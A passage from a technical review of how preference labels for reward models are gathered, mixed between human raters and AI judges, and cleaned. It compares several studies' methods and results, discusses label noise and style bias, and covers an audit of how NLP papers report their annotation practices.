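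The smaller gains are uncertain. Before the raters started, reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, which is more than the gain from unaided labelling and nearly as much as the 0.7 points the notes added. Practice may also have helped the raters with whichever set they labelled last. In the earlier experiment, the curated datasets were smaller than the uncurated one, and the team did not compare them with random subsets of the same size.

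The team tested these ingredients separately only in the first round, because each round builds on the one before and human labelling takes a long time. It also ran all eight rounds with AI judges and a reward model but no human-labelled examples. The table compares the average scores.

| Point in the process | Uncurated data | AI filtering only | With human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
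| After round 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 |
| After round 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 |
| After round 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 |

The advantage of human guidance grew from 2.5 points after the first round to 4.8 after the eighth. When the team also added discarded pairs with their labels reversed, the human-guided version reached 83.0 and the AI-only version 74.5. This comparison removes all the human guidance at once, so it can't separate the effects of the labels, the raters' tools and the examples in the prompts.

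The AI judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and the team could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models at scale. Newer judges might close some of the gap.

These experiments also measure only reward models. The team later used its finished reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 when trained with the team's older 27-billion-parameter reward model. That result supports the new dataset as a whole but does not isolate the effect of any ingredient.

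### Finding the AI's mistakes

A developer who has an AI judge label every pair of responses could pay people to correct its mistakes, but would first have to find them. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on those labels. They then sorted the pairs by the reward model's score for the response GPT-4o preferred minus its score for the other response.

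Strong agreement suggested that a pair was easy and its label correct. When strong disagreement suggested a mistake, the method reversed the label without human review. Human labelling started with pairs where the disagreement was less extreme. The method then trained the next reward model on the human-labelled pairs, each repeated four times, and on pairs whose AI labels looked reliable. After several rounds, the final reward model relabelled the whole dataset.

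On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on only 6% of pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7% of pairs. Having humans label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less, because if a quarter of the AI labels are wrong, checking a random 6% of pairs corrects only 1.5% of all labels.

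Even perfect selection could correct only 6% of labels directly, so most of the 15-point gain must have come from the reward model applying what it had learned to other pairs. The way the experiment's labels were made rendered this unusually easy. Xu and colleagues took human labels from the existing datasets, trained a reward model on all of them, and reversed the ones it disagreed with (25% in Anthropic's data and 20% in the summary data). Every "human" label therefore matched one reward model's ranking, which another reward model could learn more easily than real raters' choices. Preparing these labels also required human judgments on the full dataset, not just 6 or 7% of it.

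Oh and colleagues' uncertainty rule, by contrast, had no consistent advantage over random selection. They used it to choose which pairs to label, whereas Xu and colleagues looked for errors in existing labels. Xu and colleagues' study is therefore the only test of selecting pairs for people to correct, and it used simulated raters.

### How HyPER divides the work

Another approach is to predict which mixture of human and AI labels will train the best reward model. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a router called HyPER that does this. They developed it on MultiPref, which has GPT-4's labels as well as the human votes. Miranda's blog post for the Allen Institute for AI, also called *Hybrid preferences* (2024), explains the method's five steps.

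1. Build different versions of the dataset, each with human labels on some pairs and AI labels on the rest.
2. For each version, count how many of the pairs sent to people have certain traits, such as a long prompt or two similar responses.
3. Train a reward model on each version and record its RewardBench score.
4. Fit a regression that predicts the score from the counts.
5. Simulate many new mixtures, predict their scores without training any more reward models, and choose the mixture with the highest prediction.

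The regression is quadratic, so the benefit of human labels can shrink or reverse as their number grows. Suppose that sending n thousand prompts of a certain kind to people changes the predicted score by 2n − 0.5n² points. The first thousand adds 1.5 points and the second adds 0.5, but the third subtracts 0.5. The predicted score is therefore highest when the developer sends two thousand to people and the rest to the AI judge.

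Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures scored 7 to 13% higher on RewardBench than those trained only on human labels or only on AI labels. For MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels outperformed the all-human version. The router also worked on datasets outside its training data.

Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person, while the most complex may be as hard for people as for AI. By this account, the plain request for a letter to a landlord could go to the AI judge. A request that adds several conditions, or asks how far a tenant can go in threatening the landlord, might be worth sending to a person.

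The RewardBench gain probably overstates the benefit, because the router chose its mixtures to score well on that benchmark. On other benchmarks, where the reward models picked the best of several answers, the mixtures did only 2 to 3% better. Developing a router also requires both kinds of label on thousands of pairs, so it saves money only if it works on later data.

A simpler rule sends an item to people whenever the AI judge is unsure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule at Google DeepMind on fact-checking rather than preferences. An AI rater checked each of 1,918 sentences 50 times, and its confidence was the share of checks that gave its most common verdict. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, and the human majority verdict was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the people were right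 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The gain was small because people handled only 15% of the sentences, and it may be slightly overestimated because the researchers chose the cut-off on the same data. The rule could also work less well for preferences, because an AI judge may be unsure about two letters that are equally good, and people would disagree about them too.

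For preference data, routing has so far been tested by a proxy, since HyPER's evaluations concern reward models and the answers they pick.

### When raters see the AI's answer

Checking a suggested label may be quicker than choosing one from scratch, but the suggestion can also influence the rater. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment on this with 410 people. Participants marked themes in excerpts from community conversations, with five people labelling each excerpt. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by an AI model.

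In the main test, 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested had majority support among unaided participants. Among participants who saw the suggestions, the figure was 81 to 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people applied rose from 8% without the suggestions to as much as 38% with them.

Participants who saw GPT-4's suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster. The average time per excerpt was 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions and 54 seconds without them, although participants spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

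The suggestions also changed the apparent findings. Unaided participants found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found it in 19. GPT-4's F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added labels, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, even though GPT-4's own labels were the same.

These themes have no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the assisted labels were worse. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with known answers. Its 2,784 participants checked emissions figures against tables from company reports. They read on screen that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had planted errors in some of them.

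| Type of error | Share that people caught |
|---|---|
| Mistyped number | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the task's rules | 31% |

People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while the chance of a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. People rejected fewer AI figures when they had to supply the right figure after each rejection. Everyone saw AI figures, so the experiment doesn't show how many mistakes people would have made unaided.

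AI suggestions can raise agreement between raters without making any of them more accurate. Suppose an AI judge and each rater are right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, and each rater then sees the AI's verdict and copies it 60% of the time.

| | Raters work unaided | Raters see the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is right | 75% | 75% |
| Two raters agree | 62.5% | 76% |
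| Kappa | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| A majority of three is right | 84.4% | 78.3% |

Kappa doubles because the raters now share the AI's mistakes as well as its correct answers. For the same reason, a majority vote corrects fewer mistakes. A developer who judged quality by agreement would think the labels had improved, although the majority labels had become worse.

The type of help also matters. Jain and colleagues tried nine ways of showing people an AI rater's output on sentences the AI was unsure about, and only one significantly improved accuracy. People who saw search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those who worked alone. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

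One modest gain among nine tested versions could be chance. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the team's best result. Sending the uncertain sentences to people who saw evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for unaided people in the first round, but unaided people reached 90.3% by the last round.

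None of these three experiments used preference labels. *DxHF* (2025) presents an interface meant to help people choose between two responses. Skywork's experiment also gave raters AI help with preference pairs, but it measured the trained reward models, not how often raters adopted the AI's verdicts. Raters could copy the AI more often when labeling preferences, because a rater who finds two letters equally good has little reason to reject a suggestion.

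A developer can limit the problem by asking raters to choose before they see any AI output. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI. Raters could also label a random sample of pairs without AI help, which would show how much the AI's suggestions change their choices.

### AI labels in place of human ones

Replacing raters entirely is an older idea, which Xu and colleagues trace to *Constitutional AI* (2022) and *RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, 2023). They write that AI feedback can approximate human judgment to some extent, but that the results depend on the prompt, the difficulty of the task and the judge's ability.

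In their own experiments, they used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same pairs with different labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each trained model's answers to those of the SFT model.

| Source of labels | Anthropic's dialogue data | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| People, original labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| People, after a reward model reversed some labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |
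| The method for finding AI mistakes | 58.1% | 62.3% |

The paper's main comparison uses the altered human labels, which makes human labelling look clearly better than GPT-4o's on the dialogue data. With the original labels, humans lead by only 1.8 points on dialogue and 0.2 on summaries. Each win rate comes from about 4,000 test prompts, so sampling error alone is about 1.6 points either way. On the dialogue data, neither GPT-4o's labels nor the original human ones clearly improved on the SFT model, so the result there may depend more on the data than on who labelled it.

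The Skywork team had people and AI judges relabel its gold pairs and measured how often the new labels matched the original ones.

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

People beat the AI judges by 6 points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones. This supports reserving human time for subjective pairs, although the team had its raters start with objective ones. However, the original labels came from people who could use AI tools, so the test favours methods that combine human and AI judgement.

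The choice of benchmark can also affect which labels look better. The Skywork team trained reward models in the same way on dozens of public datasets. The table compares four of these models by their average score on seven benchmarks and their score on PPE Preference, which uses votes from visitors to the Arena site.

| Training data | Who labelled it | Average | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
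| UltraFeedback | AI | 68.8 | 64.4 |
| HelpSteer3 | Paid raters | 68.2 | 65.5 |
| Arena, 55,000 votes | Site visitors | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| Arena, 100,000 votes | Site visitors | 61.7 | 69.4 |

UltraFeedback has the highest average, but the Arena datasets are better for predicting what Arena users prefer. The team notes that most of these benchmarks use labels from AI models or automatic methods, which may favour AI-labelled training data. The Arena datasets also have an advantage on PPE Preference, because both use votes from the same site. The four datasets differ in size, prompts and responses, so this is not a controlled comparison.

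The evidence on replacing human raters is conflicting. AI labels came close to ordinary human labels in Xu and colleagues' DPO experiment, but Skywork's AI-only pipeline fell well behind people working with AI tools. In a fairer test, unaided people, people with AI tools, and a current AI judge would all label the same new pairs. Researchers would then train language models on each set of labels and have a separate group of people compare the resulting models.

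## Automatic cleaning of labels already collected

Some labels will be wrong whether people or AI models supply them, and few developers can afford to label a whole dataset twice. Many instead use software to find pairs that may be mislabeled, then either delete them or flip their labels. Deletion has worked better so far, but the results depend heavily on how the software finds these pairs.

### Finding a suspect label

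Suppose a rater clicked the wrong button, so the dataset records the long, threatening letter B as the chosen response and the short letter A as the rejected one. The table shows how the main kinds of detector in PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li's benchmark of 13 cleaning methods, would treat this pair. The scores are invented.

| Detector | How it works | Result for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | GPT-4o scores each response from 1 to 10 | A gets 8 and B gets 6, so the label is suspect |
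| Reward gap | Eight reward models trained on the same dataset score both responses, and the detector averages chosen minus rejected | The gap is −0.9, which is suspect if it falls in the lowest 10–40% |
| Vote | Six public reward models compare the responses | Four prefer A, so a majority rule flags the pair but a unanimity rule does not |
| Prompt tags | An AI model tags the prompt's topics and tasks | The prompt has few tags, so the pair goes, whatever its label |
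| Instruction-following difficulty | A language model predicts each response with and without the prompt | The prompt helps more with A than with B, so B, the recorded choice, has the higher score and the pair stays |

The last detector divides a response's perplexity given the prompt by its perplexity without the prompt. If the prompt lowers letter A's perplexity from 20 to 8, A scores 0.4. One version scores only the chosen response, and another flags pairs whose chosen response scores lower than the rejected one.

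If each of the six reward models ranked pairs correctly 80% of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority vote would catch 90% of wrong labels, while a unanimous vote would catch only 26%. The majority vote would also flag 1.7% of correct labels. Real reward models learn from overlapping data and share mistakes, so real votes are less accurate.

### When flipping should work

Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong, and a detector wrongly judges a share d of pairs, independently of the raters. Among the pairs where the label and the detector disagree, the label is wrong in a share

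$$q=\frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d)+d(1-e)}$$

This is above one half only if e is larger than d, so flipping improves the labels only if the detector makes fewer mistakes than the raters did. If 15% of labels are wrong and the detector errs on 10% of pairs, flipping 100 flagged labels corrects 61 and makes 39 wrong. If the detector errs on 20%, flipping corrects 41 and makes 59 wrong.

If a right label helps as much as a wrong one hurts, flipping flagged labels is better than deleting them when most are wrong, and keeping them is better when most are right. Deletion can still be better overall because no label can fix some pairs, such as two dangerous answers or two replies to a meaningless prompt. Suppose 100 flagged pairs include 45 wrong labels, 35 right ones and 20 pairs with two bad responses. Flipping corrects ten more labels than it spoils, but deletion is better if each bad pair does more than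 half as much harm as a wrong label.

### PrefCleanBench

Yeh and Li applied all 13 methods to four datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (Anthropic-HH), UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the chosen responses in each version, then trained it with DPO. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the trained models' answers. The table shows the average scores.

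| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| AI judge, delete | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| AI judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, delete | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, delete | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
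| Majority vote, delete | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Keep diverse prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Difficulty of chosen response, delete | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Difficulty gap, delete | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Difficulty gap, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Yeh and Li tried both deleting and flipping the pairs flagged by five detectors of bad labels, and deletion scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Deleting the pairs flagged by a majority vote gave the highest score on all four datasets. Flipping those same pairs helped only on Anthropic-HH and halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF. But only 22 of the 52 cleaned versions beat the original data, so cleaning was often harmful.

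Poor prompts help to explain why flipping did badly. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and found many such prompts, including bare greetings, vague questions and a request for product descriptions without any product data. Flipping the label on two generic or invented answers to such a prompt does not make the pair useful. The single AI judge had a related weakness on Anthropic-HH, where it had to prefer one response even when both were harmful. It therefore kept about half of these pairs, whereas the six reward models tended to disagree and remove more of them.

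The benchmark also reports how often GPT-4o rated the cleaned model's answer as better than or equal to the original model's. Because ties count as successes, two equally good models that tie on 30% of prompts would each score 65%. Of the 52 cleaned versions, 45 scored above 50%, including the flipped PKU-SafeRLHF data, which scored 55% even though its average reward had halved.

Average reward has a different problem, because reward models both choose the data and grade the result. Keeping the grader out of the vote helps, but it may still have the same biases as the reward models in the vote. Two alternative graders ranked majority-vote deletion first in six of eight cases. One of them, which is related to a reward model in the vote, scored the model trained on uncleaned UltraFeedback slightly higher than the one trained after majority-vote deletion.

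The benchmark reports no repeated training runs, and some results look unstable. A majority vote flags every pair that a unanimous vote flags, plus others. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF, deleting the unanimously flagged pairs cut the score to 3.27, while deleting the larger majority-flagged set raised it to 8.48, a difference that cleaning alone cannot easily explain. On UltraFeedback, deleting 10, 20, 30 and 40% of pairs by difficulty gap gave scores of 4.17, 3.72, 3.71 and 3.99. The majority vote's gain of 0.14 on the same dataset is small compared with these swings and could easily be chance.

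Some of the gains may also come from training on less data. The two prompt filters don't use the labels and keep only 6,000 prompts, less than 4% of Anthropic-HH, yet they raised the score by more than 0.7. The benchmark did not include random subsets of equal size, so it cannot show whether the smaller dataset caused this gain.

### Other models and training methods

Yeh and Li tested their two leading methods, majority-vote deletion and keeping complex prompts, on four other base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They also tried seven other preference-training methods on Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often majority-vote deletion raised the average reward.

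| Dataset | Other base models | Other training methods |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 4 of 4 | 7 of 7 |
| UltraFeedback | 2 of 4 | 7 of 7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4 of 4 | 6 of 7 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1 of 4 | 6 of 7 |

The benefit extended to every other model on the two datasets with many harmful requests, but to only 3 of the 8 combinations of model and dataset on the other two. Keeping complex prompts helped in 7 of all 16 combinations, so its good results with Llama 3 8B often did not extend to other models.

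### Removing one filter at a time

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored both responses in each pair with one reward model and deleted the pair if the rejected response scored higher. In four of their five datasets, the scores matched only 70–80% of the labels. They tested the trained models on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, mathematics and code, rather than grading them with a reward model.

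Applied alone, this filter raised the average score on all five datasets for both a Llama and a Qwen model, by 0.46 to 1.54 points. These ten gains are hard to attribute to chance, even without repeated runs. However, the team did not compare the filter with deleting the same number of pairs at random.

The team then combined the five datasets into a mixture called UltraMix. They kept well-written prompts, checked the order of each pair, dropped pairs whose chosen response had a low reward, and removed duplicates. In later versions, they restored some mathematics, code and instruction-following pairs. The table shows the results of leaving filters out.

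| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Tülu 3 data | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Tülu 3 data, order check only | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| Mixture, order check only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Mixture, prompt-quality filter only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| Mixture, everything except the order check | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| UltraMix, full recipe | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Djuhera and colleagues conclude that checking the order matters but is not the main source of improvement, because on its own it did worse than the other partial recipes. Yet dropping it from the full recipe lowered the score by more than three points, which is more than UltraMix's lead over the Tülu 3 data. The filters seem to depend on one another, so no single ablation can show how much each contributes. For a developer who already has a good dataset, the third row may matter most, because a single inexpensive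 check added nearly a point.

UltraMix is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data, and six other models also scored 1.1 to 1.9 points higher when trained on it. Its lead is probably somewhat inflated, because the team added the extra pairs after seeing which benchmarks the first version did badly on, then tested the result on the same benchmarks.

### Where flipping has worked

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) introduced the reward-gap method and took a more favourable view of flipping labels. It found that the 20% of pairs with the smallest gaps harmed the reward model, and that flipping the labels of incorrectly labelled pairs improved the model's performance on validation data. The Skywork team also got its best result with data that included discarded pairs with their labels flipped.

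Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, compared flipping labels with deleting pairs more directly on Anthropic-HH. They showed a language model each pair, first alone and then after an example, which was one of 15 pairs with similar prompts. They measured how much that example changed the probability of the pair's recorded label, and treated pairs with unusually large rises or falls as suspect. Gemini 3.1 Pro then examined each of the 8,500 most suspect pairs beside the similar pair that contradicted it most. The table shows how often DPO models trained on each version of the data agreed with the human labels on 8,535 test pairs.

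| Treatment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No cleaning | 68.45% |
| Delete the errors that Gemini confirmed | 68.76% |
| Delete nearly all suspect pairs without asking Gemini | 68.79% |
| Flip 2,890 confirmed errors and delete 974 | 68.96% |

Flipping and deletion were effectively tied. Flipping scored 0.2 points higher, a difference of 17 test pairs, but each version had one full training run, and the first deletion version used an earlier build of the training software. Flipping performed poorly in PrefCleanBench. The results probably differ because Song and colleagues flipped a label only after a second check had found that it was reversed.

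Automatic cleaning therefore belongs in the group with conflicting results. Deleting pairs that independent reward models rank in the opposite order from the label has the strongest support, but it doesn't get the top grade because it hasn't been compared with random deletion. Flipping labels is riskier and needs better evidence that each label is wrong.

### How many labels are wrong

Song and colleagues found an error in the Anthropic-HH test set in which a user who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive. The rater preferred a response suggesting that the user try driving first over one that advised against driving and offered to call a car. Few people would defend that label, but most questionable labels are less clearly wrong, and estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely.

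| Who checked the Anthropic-HH labels | Share of labels they disagreed with |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, looking for clear errors in random pairs | 15% |
| The reward model Xu and colleagues trained on the data | 25% |
| Three language models asked to pick the better response | 35–39% |
| Fifty online participants in *Aligning to Illusions* | 44% |

These rates measure disagreement, and the checkers make mistakes too. If labels and checker were each wrong 15% of the time, independently, they would disagree on about 25% of pairs, and the label would be wrong in only half of those. AI judges disagree even about clear errors. In a set of 448 suspect test pairs, models from Google, Meta and Anthropic found clear errors in 38%, 35% and 25%, respectively.

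The same uncertainty affects other datasets. Djuhera and colleagues' reward model disagreed with at least a fifth of UltraFeedback's labels, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) counts only 6.1% of the dataset's pairs as noisy. An audit is more informative if it separates wrong labels from ambiguous pairs. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge each Anthropic-HH pair four times. They removed pairs that split 2–2 as too ambiguous, and separately removed pairs with toxic chosen responses, identical responses or an empty response.

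### How much random error training tolerates

If software flips each label at random with probability ε, the chance that the data favours A over B becomes

$$\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(z)$$

where z is A's true score minus B's. For any ε below one half, the better response still wins more often than it loses. Random errors therefore weaken a preference without reversing it, and more data can make up for them. By the earlier measure of information, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)².

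| Labels flipped | A 90% preference appears as | Labels needed for the same information |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 74% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 66% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 58% | 25 times |

Large datasets can offset much of this loss. OpenAI's summarization team gained only about 1.1 points of accuracy from doubling its data, so at that rate 30% noise would lower accuracy by about three points.

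Experiments broadly agree that training tolerates many wrong labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four datasets and concluded that performance held up until 30–40% of labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. These percentages understate the loss because guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model that drops from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found benchmark scores close to normal with 25% random noise, although scores fell more on hard chat and reasoning than on safety.

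Wrong labels can also damage a reward model without lowering its accuracy much. In *Aligning to Illusions*, flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Flipping 16% halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses for a small reward model; for a larger one, it took 33%. With half the labels flipped, using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers was no better than picking at random, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising.

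Another option is to leave the data alone and change the loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) replaces the ordinary loss ℓ with

$$\tilde{\ell}(z)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on clean labels. The method assumes the flip rate is known, though in practice its developers tune it. In PrefCleanBench, the robust loss on uncleaned data scored below ordinary DPO on all four datasets, and majority-vote deletion improved it on all four. That suggests real errors are not simple random flips.

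### Errors that share a direction

Real errors cluster on certain kinds of pairs. *Aligning to Illusions* tested the effect of such clustering by flipping 30% of labels. Flipping labels on the pairs with the largest margins left the reward signal largely intact, while flipping them on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) seems to find the opposite. Training still improved with more comparisons in roughly the predicted way, even though 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong. The simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry model, so their mistakes also fell mainly on close pairs. But a Bradley–Terry rater never picks the worse response more than half the time, however close the pair. The targeted experiment reversed every label in the group, so those labels consistently favored the worse response.

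Collecting more data does not correct this kind of error, just as it does not correct raters' shared preference for long letters. Software bugs can also cause such errors. *Aligning to Illusions* describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback. Fixing it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug only by reading the data, months after the dataset's release.

Some consistent errors are harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* shifted the graded labels systematically and found little change in benchmark scores. A rater who calls every "slightly better" response "much better" exaggerates the preferences but keeps their order. Consistent errors do damage when they are tied to a feature of the responses, such as length, because the model can learn to favor that feature instead of quality.

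Automatic cleaning can make such errors worse. A reward model trained on data that favours long letters will score letter B above letter A. It will flag the pairs in which a rater correctly preferred the shorter letter. Deleting those pairs removes the evidence against the bias.

### Adding pairs to correct a style bias

A reward model can learn a style bias even when every label is right. If better letters tend to be longer, the model may learn to reward length, and the developer has no wrong label to delete or flip. The developer can instead add counterfactual pairs, in which the two responses have the same content but different styles. For example, an AI model could pad letter A from 80 words to 300 without adding information, and the developer would mark the original as chosen.

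The number of added pairs matters. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs of equally good letters, and the longer letter wins 70 of them. The reward model learns to score the longer letter log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher. The table shows how adding pairs with the same difference in length changes this gap.

| Added pairs | Longer letter wins | Learned gap for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.85 |
| 40, shorter letter always chosen | 50% | 0 |
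| 100, shorter letter always chosen | 35% | −0.62 |
| 100, each letter chosen half the time | 60% | 0.41 |

Always labeling the shorter letter as preferred can fully remove the length bias, but too many such pairs teach the model to prefer short answers. Splitting the labels evenly avoids that risk but never removes the bias completely. With either method, the rewriting must not change the content. If the longer version of the landlord letter adds a useful legal deadline, marking it as rejected teaches the model to avoid helpful detail.

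Random label noise can also make a reward model rely more on style. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped. At the other extreme, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* found that reward models trained only on the pairs with the strongest preferences also learned surface patterns.

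PrefCleanBench, UltraMix, and the experiment by Song and colleagues all delete or flip existing pairs, so none compares counterfactual pairs with cleaning. A direct test would train a separate model on each of four versions of the same biased dataset, with suspect pairs deleted, suspect pairs flipped, counterfactual pairs added, or the same number of ordinary pairs added. People would then compare answers of similar length from the trained models, so that a preference for long answers could not determine the result.

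## What published work reports about its data

To check a filter or a cut-off, outsiders need to know who labeled the data, what instructions the labelers had and which pairs the team discarded. Papers often omit these details. The best figures on how often this happens come from an audit of human annotation across language research, and preference data makes up only a small part of that annotation.

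### An audit of 2,667 annotation tasks

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined natural language processing (NLP) research published at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) venues from 2018 to 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "human evaluation" and kept 1,603 papers. These contained 2,667 annotation tasks, since one paper can include several, such as crowd workers building a dataset and the paper's own authors rating a model's output. For each task, Gemini 3.1 Pro filled in 26 categories, including recruitment, pay, workload and how disagreements were handled.

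To check the model, a team of 12 coded 72 tasks from 41 other papers by hand and agreed on final answers. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 between the model and those answers, and 0.59 between two people working independently. The model was therefore about as reliable as one person coding alone, but its reliability varied widely between categories.

| Detail | Tasks with this detail reported | Alpha between the model and the settled answers |
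|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 90.4% | 0.38 |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% | 0.43 |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% | 0.64 |
| Rater training | 18.7% | 0.69 |

The figures for language proficiency and training are the most reliable. For recruitment, the model had to classify the people who did the work, which is harder than detecting whether a paper mentions them. The low alpha may therefore understate the reliability of the 90.4% figure. The figure for guidelines is rough because even the human coders often disagreed about whether a paper had released enough for someone to repeat the task.

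A high reporting rate can also overstate how much papers disclose. The audit counts rater expertise as reported for 86.5% of tasks, but that includes 1,061 tasks that the model classed as needing no special knowledge. Papers described the raters' level of expertise for only about 47% of tasks. However, a team may train its raters without mentioning it, so an unreported step may still have happened.

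### The 2022 checklist

In 2022, ACL venues introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist, which asks authors about their data, annotation and ethics. To look for an effect, Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of applicable details that the paper reported. They then fitted an interrupted time series:

$$\text{score}=b_0+b_1t+b_2P+b_3\,tP+\text{error}$$

If t counts years from 2022 and P is 0 before the checklist and 1 afterwards, b₁ is the earlier yearly trend, b₂ is any sudden jump and b₃ is the change in the trend. Suppose scores had been rising by two percentage points a year and reached 46% in 2021. Continuing that trend would give 48% in 2022, so only a score above 48% would count as a jump.

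Scores rose steadily until 2021, increased modestly in 2022 and then grew more slowly. The researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement, but this doesn't show that the checklist failed. Only four years of data precede the checklist, so the projected trend is uncertain, and scores capped at 100% could not have kept rising at the same rate indefinitely. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS had introduced the checklist that this one was based on in 2021, so some authors may have changed their habits early. The test also has no comparison group of venues without a checklist.

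Scores levelled off at about the same time for papers that use annotation to build a dataset and for those that use it to evaluate models. This counts against one possible explanation for the slowdown, which is that more papers now use annotation for evaluation, where authors report less. Changes in opposite directions also partly cancel out in the average.

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
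|---|---|---|
| Released guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Rater training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Specific rate of pay | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| A measure of agreement | 34.5% | 42.0% |
| Number of raters per item | 68.9% | 63.2% |
| Filtering after annotation | 28.1% | 23.9% |

The last two details matter most for judging how a team built its labels, and both became less common. The share of tasks that used crowd workers dropped from 47% to 25%, which may explain part of the fall in filtering, since teams that employ students or experts may see less need for it.

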